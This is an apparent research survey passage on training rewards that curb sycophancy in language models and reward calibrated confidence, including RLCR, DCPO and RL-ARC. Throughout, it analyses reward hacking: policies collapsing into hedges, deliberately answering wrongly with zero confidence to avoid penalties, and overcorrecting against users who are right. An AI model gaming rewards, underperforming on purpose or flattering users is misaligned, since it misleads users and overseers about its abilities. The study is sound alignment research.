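To choose λ, the team sampled 32 responses to each prompt in a set about poems and measured how much *R* and *S* varied. They set λ so that the variation in λ*S* was on average three-quarters of the variation in *R*. For example, if *R* typically varied by 2 points and *S* by 6, λ would be 0.25. This keeps the original reward dominant, but the rule of thumb doesn't account for how strongly the reward model favours agreement.

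The test used best-of-*N* sampling with *N* up to 32. The policy commented on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after "I really like the poem" and once after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The positivity gap is the share of poems on which the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus the share on which it became more positive when the user disliked it. The gap is near zero for a policy that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for a fully sycophantic one. Starling-LM, an open model trained by reinforcement learning, had a gap of 63 points.

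With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap grew with *N* under the original reward. The penalty was designed to fix this problem, and the gap shrank under the penalized reward. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the gap already shrank under the original reward, and the penalty made it shrink faster.

This early demonstration used best-of-32 sampling, which can only choose among responses the policy already writes. Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether reinforcement learning would teach the policy to exploit the probe's mistakes, and they left the effect on response quality to future work. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4, the judge, changed its verdict in 17.5% of cases when the two comments swapped places, so they made every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

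Their most useful lesson was that the probe's training data needed examples of correct agreement. The first dataset contained only opinion questions and labelled agreement as sycophantic, so a probe trained on it alone penalized all agreement, which would include agreement that the Earth is round. To fix this, the team added film-review snippets with clear positive or negative sentiment, which the user described either correctly or incorrectly. A response counted as sycophantic only if it repeated the user's mistake. To rule out plain ignorance, the team kept only snippets that a related model classified correctly without a hint.

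A probe trained on a hundred questions about film reviews may not be able to recognise justified agreement about medicine or history. In one of the paper's illustrations, the probe rates "authenticity" and "integrity" as the least sycophantic words in an answer about staying true to one's values. Papadatos and Freedman take this as a sign that the probe tracks meaning. But a probe that only responds to words about honesty would give the same result, and flattering answers can contain those words too.

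### Splitting the score into parts

A single sycophancy score can conflate two failures. A model may drop a sound answer because the user claims authority, or it may ignore the evidence provided. Penalizing changes of answer discourages the first failure but can encourage the second, because a model can avoid the penalty by never changing its answer. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, therefore built a reward from five terms.

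Their training data vary the evidence in the prompt and the pressure from the user separately. One example asks whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One version of the prompt cites a Finnish trial in which employment held steady and wellbeing rose. The other cites estimates that a basic income would shrink the labour supply and cost $3 trillion a year. The model first answers each version with no opinion from the user, to provide a baseline. The user then asserts that a basic income would reduce poverty, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. With two sets of evidence and three levels of authority, each question yields six prompts. The team made 800 such groups of prompts in mathematics, physics, political science and general opinion.

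A small language model trained to compare texts estimates the probability that one text entails or contradicts another. In the table, *b* is the baseline answer for the evidence in the prompt, *o* is the user's opinion and *y* is the response.

| Term | Score | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − P(*b* contradicts *y*) | Dropping an answer because the user claims authority |
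| Context fidelity | P(*b* entails *y*) | Ignoring the evidence |
| Position consistency | P(*b* entails *y*) − P(*b* contradicts *y*), only when the evidence opposes the user | Avoiding a position |
| Agreement penalty, subtracted | 1 for hedging language, plus P(*o* entails *y*) | Vague or automatic agreement |
| Factual correctness | P(*b* entails *y*), only in mathematics and physics | Losing the correct answer |

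The total reward is a weighted sum. The team chose the weights through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, but does not report their values.

Suppose that every weight is one, the evidence opposes the user and the question is a matter of opinion. An answer that follows the evidence scores about 1 on each of the first three terms and has no penalty, for a total of 3. "Both sides have a point" scores 1 for pressure resistance because it contradicts nothing, 0 on the next two terms and −1 for hedging, for a total of 0. An answer that gives in to the user scores 0 on the first two terms, −1 for contradicting the baseline and −1 for repeating the user's opinion, for a total of −2. With only the first two terms, the scores would be 2, 1 and 0, so hedging would score half as much as following the evidence.

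None of the reward terms comes from a model of human preferences, so the experiment shows how the terms work together, but not how they would perform when a competing preference reward favours agreement.

The "factual correctness" term does not use an answer key either. It has the same formula as context fidelity, so on factual questions it only increases that term's weight. It also rewards agreement with whichever baseline matches the evidence in the prompt, so it can reward contradictory answers to the same physics question, even though they cannot both be true. In effect, the reward has four distinct parts, none of which directly measures whether an answer is true.

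#### Collapse into short answers

In the team's first attempt, the policy drifted towards short, hedging answers. By step 400, the average response had fallen below 60 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting policy had risen to 0.74. Training could not recover because when all four responses in a GRPO group are brief hedges with the same reward, every advantage is zero.

Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to imitate its pressure-free baseline answers, then used a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.2) and gave no reward to any response under 60 words. The final Llama 3.1 model's responses averaged about 271 tokens.

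#### What the ablations and transfer tests found

Removing a term from the reward for Llama 3.1 mostly worsened the corresponding measure. Without the pressure-resistance term, the average shift between answers under low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the agreement penalty, a score for hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29. Removing position consistency reduced the difference between answers to opposing evidence from 0.42 to 0.24.

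This is weaker evidence for separate skills than it looks. The measures use the same text-comparison model as the rewards and nearly the same formulas, so dropping a reward term will tend to worsen the corresponding measure. The paper also defines two of the measures in incompatible ways. One of them is supposed to be an average of probabilities, which can't be negative, yet the results include −0.78.

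The reward's measured effect also depends on the starting point. On factual questions, the original Llama 3.1 had a pressure shift of 0.030. Imitating the baselines raised it to 0.143, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 0.031, so part of the reward's effect was to undo damage from the imitation step. Across seven models, the share of pressured answers that kept their original stance rose only from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions, because the models already rarely changed their stance under pressure.

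The better evidence comes from SycophancyEval, which uses forms of pressure that the training data did not contain. When a user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1. Similar gains in models from different developers suggest that the training taught more than resistance to a particular phrase. But the trained models were still sycophantic on 53 to 64% of these questions. The rate of giving in to "Are you sure?" fell by at most 4 points, partly because it was low to begin with.

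Mohsin and colleagues also report gains of 11 to 18 points on parts of ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy. They found no improvement on its tests of framing and moral sycophancy, which require the model to question a premise rather than resist a claim of authority.

### Putting a price on agreement and disagreement

Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, make the policy choose openly between three actions: asking for clarification, aligning with the user, or countering the user. Each action has a cost, which the reward weighs against getting the answer right:

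$$R = w_{\text{acc}}\,\mathrm{acc} - w_{\text{ask}}\,n_{\text{ask}} - w_{\text{counter}}\,n_{\text{counter}} - w_{\text{align}}\,s$$

Here acc is accuracy when there is an answer key, so the main reward on those questions is verifiable. The variable *n* is the number of times the policy takes an action, and *s* measures agreement with the user's suggested answer. The penalty for countering applies only when the user has not tried to sway the policy, and the penalty for aligning applies only when the user has.

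During training, the policy holds several conversations with a simulated user under each setting of the weights. The team groups the conversations by their sequence of actions, picks the group with the highest average reward, and trains the policy to imitate the best conversation in it. Another component learns to predict suitable weights from the user's message, so nobody has to set them by hand when the model is in use.

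The weights affect how the policy behaves. On questions with false premises, Llama-3-8B aligned with the user as its first move 84% of the time when asking and aligning carried no penalty. When both were heavily penalized, it countered first 84% of the time. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, misleading hints had reduced the model's accuracy to 44.8%, and training raised it to 64.5%, compared with 61.4% for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 54.9%, compared with 52.8% for DPO.

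The sycophancy figures are harder to interpret. For Gemma3-12B, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 50% to 9% on MMLU-Redux and by at least two-thirds on every other benchmark. Yet on average, training corrected only 29.8% of the same model's previously sycophantic answers. If both figures cover the same prompts, they can't both be right. The accuracy gains are more useful for comparing the methods, and they show a modest advantage over Direct Preference Optimization.

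### Hard cases

When the user is right, a judge can handle the case if it knows the answer or can look it up, but its criteria also matter. The criteria for Anthropic's classifier were willingness to push back, holding a position under challenge, giving praise in proportion to merit and speaking frankly. Read literally, all of these except the one about praise could count against a response that simply confirms a sound plan. The probe depends on whether the reward model's activations separate justified from unjustified agreement, and Fein and colleagues found the two hard to separate.

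Mohsin and colleagues' agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, as it does in half of their prompts. With all weights equal to one, an answer that agrees could earn 1 for pressure resistance and 1 for fidelity, then lose 1 for matching the user's opinion, for a total of 1. A bland answer that takes no position and avoids hedging words would also earn 1. The actual penalty was probably smaller, because a one-sentence opinion rarely entails everything in a longer answer. The trained Llama 3.1 also did not start contradicting users who were right. On these prompts, the share of answers that kept the evidence-based stance rose from 97.9% to 98.4% on factual questions and from 94.1% to 97.3% on opinion questions. This measure counts only contradictions, so it would miss answers that merely became vaguer.

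A good model should change its mind if the user gives it a reason to. Mohsin and colleagues distinguish a doctor who explains how the body processes a drug, which is evidence, from one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me", which is pressure. In their training data, however, the evidence always comes in a separate passage, and the user supplies only an opinion and a credential. If the user's message contained a good argument that the baseline prompt lacked, the pressure-resistance term would penalize the policy for accepting it. A developer could avoid this by including the argument in the baseline prompt without the appeal to authority.

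The line is even harder to draw in relationship advice. Anthropic trains against several forms of pushback, including a flood of one-sided detail, but some of those details may be true and relevant. Ranaldi and Pucci's policy can ask a question first, which is often sensible if the drawbacks of asking are not too great.

**Questions with no right answer.** When there is no right answer, a score can still check whether the response changes with the user's opinion. The positivity gap does this for poems. The labels used to train the probe go further and treat neutral feedback as the non-sycophantic response even when the user likes the poem, so a policy trained against that probe could become lukewarm about good poems. Mohsin and colleagues, by contrast, penalize hedging, and their examples classify an answer that describes merits on both sides of the basic-income debate as sycophantic. On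 a question where informed people disagree, such an answer may be the most accurate one. The same penalty could also discourage honest expressions of doubt. "Effects of one correction on other traits" covers this kind of side effect.

A response can comfort a distressed user without endorsing what they believe. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The company attributes this partly to models acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy but not reinforcing them. A score for agreement alone does not reward doing this well. Anthropic's broader grade for relationship scenarios can reward it if the constitution and the grader give weight to kindness.

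Mohsin and colleagues tested prompts in which users had invested years of effort in an opinion. The trained Llama 3.1 did better than the original under every other kind of pressure, but on these prompts the share of answers that kept their stance went from 93.4% to 93.1%. The change means little with only about 33 such prompts, but training with this reward gave the policy no practice with emotional appeals.

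### Overcorrection

A policy that contradicts everyone can get a perfect sycophancy score on a test in which the user is always wrong. Such tests are common. Ranaldi and Pucci's simulated user, for example, always suggests a wrong answer when the question has an answer key. After training, Llama-3-8B scored 4.3 points higher on MMLU-Redux with misleading hints than the untrained model did without hints. Training may have improved its answers in general, but the model may also have learned to rule out whatever the user suggests, which helps on a multiple-choice test with wrong hints but would be harmful in a conversation with someone who is right.

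Correct hints would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a policy answers 70% of questions correctly without a hint. If accuracy falls to 50% with wrong hints and stays near 70% with correct ones, the policy is sycophantic. If it falls to 60% with correct hints and rises to 75% with wrong ones, the policy has overcorrected.

Overshooting can also be mistaken for improvement when a measure's ideal value is zero. On SycophancyEval's feedback test, the original Llama 3.1 was almost unaffected by whether the text was presented as the user's own, with a gap of 0.005. After training, the gap was −0.018, a small bias in the other direction. Mohsin and colleagues count this as an improvement because they treat lower values as better, so a much larger negative gap would have counted as a greater improvement. With 200 prompts, the difference between the two gaps may be noise.

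Overcorrection has also appeared in released products. Anthropic emphasized pushback when training Claude Haiku 4.5, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. These reports are more about tone than false disagreement, so they do not show how often the models reject true claims.

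### When measures of sycophancy disagree

In a small student experiment at Stanford, sycophancy scores from a judge model and an internal probe moved slightly in opposite directions after the same training. Tests based only on a model's responses can also disagree. Anthropic had one Claude model act out long conversations with the model under test while another graded the transcripts. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic also asked the same three models to continue older conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%.

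Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. A model can avoid sycophancy in a fresh conversation and still have difficulty reversing an earlier answer that it treats as its own. The low percentages may also partly reflect conversations that needed no correction, because Anthropic did not specifically select ones in which the earlier response was wrong.

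## Calibration rewards for checkable answers

When training questions come with an answer key, calibration is easier to reward than non-sycophancy. A program checks the answer, and a formula computes a score from the result and the policy's stated confidence. The main reward in this work is verifiable, so the results may not carry over to training with a learned preference score.

### Three measures of confidence

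Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy over groups of answers. The evaluator sorts *N* answers into *M* groups by stated confidence, often ten, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in group *B_m*. The Brier score is the average over individual answers of (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

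AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three policies each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly.

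| Policy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Says 90% on 50 questions (45 right) and 30% on the rest (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Says 100% when right and 99% when wrong | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The first policy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The third policy's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but a user who believed its 99% would be badly misled. The Brier score penalizes both problems, so it is a natural candidate for a reward.

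### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

The usual verifiable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. The reward also does not depend on stated confidence, so it does not discourage a policy from claiming certainty.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got most of the problems wrong.

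One simple remedy is to give partial credit for declining to answer. If "I don't know" earns *c*, a policy does best to answer only when its chance of success is above *c*. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that ordinary training handles this reward badly. In a maze task with an easy safe exit, the policy's use of the exit fell towards zero when the credit was 0.1, but the policy learned to exit every time at every tested credit of 0.3 or more. A policy that starts with a low success rate gains more by giving up, and once it stops trying, it gets almost no feedback to help it improve.

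Their solution is to maximise (1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log P(no error). The logarithms keep the training signal strong even when success is rare. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. But a policy trained this way learns only whether its chance of success is above or below a threshold. If it reported its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, users could choose their own threshold.

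### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the policy for both an answer and a confidence, and score them together. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Its reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is

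$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

because the bracket expands to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Damani and colleagues' theorem has two parts, and both follow from the right-hand side. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, so honesty about confidence is the best policy. An honest policy then earns *p*², which grows with *p*, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right.

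Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| What the policy does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Answers and says 60% | 0.36 |
| Answers and says 100% | 0.20 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer and says 0% | 0 |

The last option is perfectly calibrated, and it would be the best strategy on every question where the policy was not already certain if the reward were the Brier term alone. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy with only the Brier term, it soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

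### How heavily the calibration term can count

The Brier term is an auxiliary reward, so a developer might want to give it more weight. Let that weight be *w*. At a stated confidence *q*, a correct answer earns 1 − *w*(1 − *q*)² and a wrong answer earns −*wq*². The difference is

$$1 - w(1 - 2q)$$

With *w* = 1, a correct answer earns 2*q* more reward than a wrong one given with the same stated confidence *q*, so it never earns less. With *w* = 2, the difference is 4*q* − 1, so a policy that states a confidence below 25% earns more if its answer is wrong.

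A policy has an incentive to fail on purpose whenever its chance of success *p* is between 0 and 1 − 1/*w*. In that range, an honest attempt earns *p* − *wp*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative, while a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0 at any weight. With *w* = 2, the policy does better by giving up on every question where its chance of success is below 50%. At 30%, for example, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. With *w* = 1.1, the incentive exists only when the chance of success is below about 9%.

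The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. All of them reward honest confidence, but not all can safely be combined with a correctness reward. Damani and colleagues' proof requires that the penalty for a correct answer exceed the penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence *q* by no more than the reward for being correct. For the Brier score, the excess is 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1.

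Log loss fails this test. It charges −ln *q* for a correct answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so the penalty for being right with a very low confidence has no upper limit. In the 60% example, the honest answer now earns

$$0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

and the deliberate error, at 0, wins. Honest answers come out ahead only above a success rate of about 65%.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to check this. The policy saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, and it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With log loss it gave the invalid answer on nearly every question. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy was only 2.6 points lower with log loss than with the Brier score, and the team saw no sign of deliberate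 errors.

### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, and a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Each policy reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analyzed what might be wrong with it, and stated a confidence. One policy trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. Two-thirds of these questions had one or both of the needed paragraphs removed to create real uncertainty. Another policy trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each was then tested on the material it had trained on and on several unfamiliar datasets.

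| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | ECE, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

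The loss of accuracy on HotpotQA is small and could be sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions. The gain in calibration is large, but the starting point was very poor. The policy trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly what a policy would score if it were right 63% of the time and always claimed certainty.

Much of the improvement in ECE could therefore come from learning one number, the average accuracy. A policy that always gave 62% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR reached a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.69, and its stated confidences covered the whole range. So it learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones, though far from perfectly.

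A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only policy's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But this method requires a second model of the same size, and on datasets the HotpotQA policy was not trained on, the classifier's AUROC was 0.58 against RLCR's 0.68. Giving partial credit of 0.5 for abstaining left the ECE on HotpotQA at 0.31.

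The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. Asking the correctness-only policy to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR's answers raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

An ECE above 0.2 on unfamiliar data is still high, and the averages include some flukes. On CommonsenseQA, for example, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the policy trained on correctness alone looked well calibrated because it was about 90% confident in every answer.

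#### The cost of a warm-up

In mathematics, RLCR's analyses tended to be generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This gave the best calibration but cut accuracy on unfamiliar data to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

Most of the accuracy loss was a formatting error, although the team first suspected that the model had forgotten what it knew. Their reading of the responses showed that the model often worked out the correct answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a habit from mathematics training. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed this. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model not to put numbers there arbitrarily brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

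### Testing the limit on the weight

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen rewards for correctness, confidence or both. Three have labels that are easy to misread: "Brier Score" has no correctness term, "Brier-1" is the RLCR reward, and "Brier-2" is correctness minus twice the Brier penalty. The accuracies below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model than the one in the original RLCR experiments, and cover only some of the reported difficulty levels.

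| Test questions | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Brier Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

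The HotpotQA rows fit the weight argument well. With a weight of 2, a model should get more reward from giving up only if its chance of success is below 50%. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the model is usually right, accuracy hardly changed. With paragraphs missing, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some of the trained models' responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

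The mathematics rows fit the 50% threshold less well. Hard BigMath problems have a success rate well below 50%, yet Brier-2 did almost no damage. The 32% average may combine problems that the model nearly always solves with others that it almost never solves, and giving up on the second kind barely lowers accuracy. On DeepMath, Brier-2 destroyed accuracy even on the easy problems, where a policy trained on correctness succeeds 53% of the time. The threshold applies to the success rate at each moment of training, so a policy that starts below 50% may give up before it has learned enough to make trying worthwhile, even if it could eventually have passed 50%.

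Tan and colleagues also report broadly similar results for two other models on fewer datasets. Scaling log loss down to about 19% of its normal size closed most of its loophole and kept accuracy close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone.

The theorem identifies the best policy for a reward, but it does not guarantee that training will reach it. The paper's "Brier-log Hybrid" scheme satisfies the theory because it never makes a deliberate error the better choice, but it scored only 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems, 20 points below training with the correctness reward alone.

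The comparison also included rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. In most runs, the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. A developer who considers overconfidence the worse fault can therefore choose a reward that penalises it more heavily while keeping honest confidence optimal.

### When accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with either a correctness-only reward or RLCR, and found that RLCR was less accurate on hard problems. It scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for correctness alone, and 26.7% on a set of recent programming problems, compared with 32.0%. On MATH-500, which is easier, RLCR scored slightly higher, at 90.2% against 88.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about two problems, but RLCR also scored lower on AIME 2025, by a smaller margin.

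The reward formula may partly explain why performance suffers most on hard problems. Under RLCR, a correct answer receives 2*q* more reward than a wrong one at the same confidence *q*. If the policy has learned to report 10% confidence on hard problems, solving one adds only 0.2 to the reward, compared with 1 if only correctness were rewarded. At 90% confidence, solving a problem adds 1.8. The policy still has an incentive to succeed in both cases, but it is weakest where the policy has most to learn. GRPO's reward normalisation can offset some of this.

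Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation, that improving an overconfident policy's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. They assume that the policy is more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones. Making correct responses more likely then raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that under these conditions the gradients for the two goals, meaning the directions in which training would change the policy, have a negative inner product.

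The proof in the paper's main text treats accuracy as a fixed target when it works out the calibration gradient. But accuracy rises too as correct responses become more common, and this narrows the gap from the other side. With squared error as the calibration loss, counting both changes makes the inner product proportional to

$$(\bar q - p)\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Cov}(a, q)\big]$$

where $\bar q$ is average confidence. For an overconfident policy the first factor is positive. The second cannot be negative, because confidence differs by at most 1 between correct and wrong responses. So the two goals do not conflict in this case, and the proof is weaker support for a basic trade-off than the measured losses on hard problems are.

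#### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

Separating the reward for correctness from the reward for calibration seems to help. Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), applies the first to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the second to the tokens of the stated confidence. A poor confidence estimate therefore doesn't directly penalize the reasoning before it. The confidence target combines the correctness of the individual answer with the share of correct answers in its GRPO group, which is a steadier signal than a single outcome.

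Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO has a theoretical weakness, however, because it penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time on a question and cannot tell which of its attempts are correct. If the two parts of the target count equally, the target is 0.8 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. Stating 80% confidence minimises the expected absolute difference, because 0.8 is the more common target. With a squared difference, the best confidence to state would be 60%, which matches the success rate. DCPO's measured calibration was still good, perhaps because the policy could often tell which attempts were sound.

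#### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward but ask for a second number, the policy's confidence that its reasoning is sound. Call this *r*, and let *q* be the confidence in the answer as before. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\mathrm{pos}}\,(q - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_{\mathrm{neg}}\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

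A policy loses reward if it states high confidence in a correct answer but has low confidence in the reasoning that produced it. A policy that has high confidence in its reasoning and answers incorrectly receives an additional penalty.

With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost and improved calibration at the same time.

| Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | ECE, unfamiliar data |
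|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, RL-ARC recovered only part of the accuracy lost with RLCR. Accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% with correctness alone, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. Lee and Lee also tested the two penalties separately on unfamiliar data. Using only the penalty on wrong answers gave the lowest ECE, 0.15, and using only the penalty on correct answers gave the highest accuracy, 47.5%.

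The extra penalties also change which stated confidence gives the highest expected reward. With both weights at 1 and a 60% chance of being right, the policy does best by stating about 48% for its answer. RL-ARC's reward thus encourages underconfidence. This could explain part of its advantage on unfamiliar data, where language models are usually overconfident, but it could worsen calibration in a policy that was already well calibrated. The policy still gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, because it can get the same reward of 0 by attempting the question and stating zero for both numbers.

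### Confidence that barely moves

RLCR can lower ECE without making confidence more informative. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and saw ECE fall while AUROC did not rise. The model kept reporting one of a few high confidence values. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

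They trace this to the model's behavior before reinforcement learning. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples. If the policy states a confidence of 30% once in a thousand attempts, the reward for that response has very little influence on the next update. Arora and colleagues' policies stopped attempting hard tasks for a similar reason. The scarcity of low-confidence samples may also explain why, in the original RLCR work, HotpotQA training brought Qwen2.5-7B's ECE down to 0.03 but Qwen3-8B's only to 0.23.

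Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and that response's correctness (1 or 0). A correct response to a question with a 40% success rate gets 0.7, and a wrong one gets 0.2. They then balance the data so that every confidence value is equally common, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses. Across 16 benchmarks and five calibration methods, this stage improved calibration and AUROC with comparable accuracy, so a warm-up does not have to do the damage that Damani and colleagues' version did.

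In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from writing confidence as text. If the right confidence is 60%, a policy that reports 50% half the time and 70% the rest incurs an extra Brier penalty equal to the variance of its reports, here 0.01. It can avoid this penalty by always reporting the same number, and in practice trained models settle on a few values. When the number is sampled, the reward also indicates only how good it was, not whether to raise or lower it.

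Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary and computes confidence from their relative probabilities, so confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. A regression loss adjusts it directly, while the policy gradient still rewards correct answers. The researchers report better accuracy and calibration than RLCR and DCPO on both mathematics and programming. CREDO's calibration term is mainly an extra loss rather than an auxiliary reward, and it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

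### Confidence in several answers

Some questions have more than one good answer, and others don't give enough information to settle on one. A patient with abdominal pain and a fever might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a list of *K* different answers, each with its own confidence:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

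Each correct answer adds 1 to the reward, but each Brier penalty is weighted by 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of answers. With three answers, the calibration weight per answer is 1/3, well below the level at which deliberate errors would start to increase the total reward.

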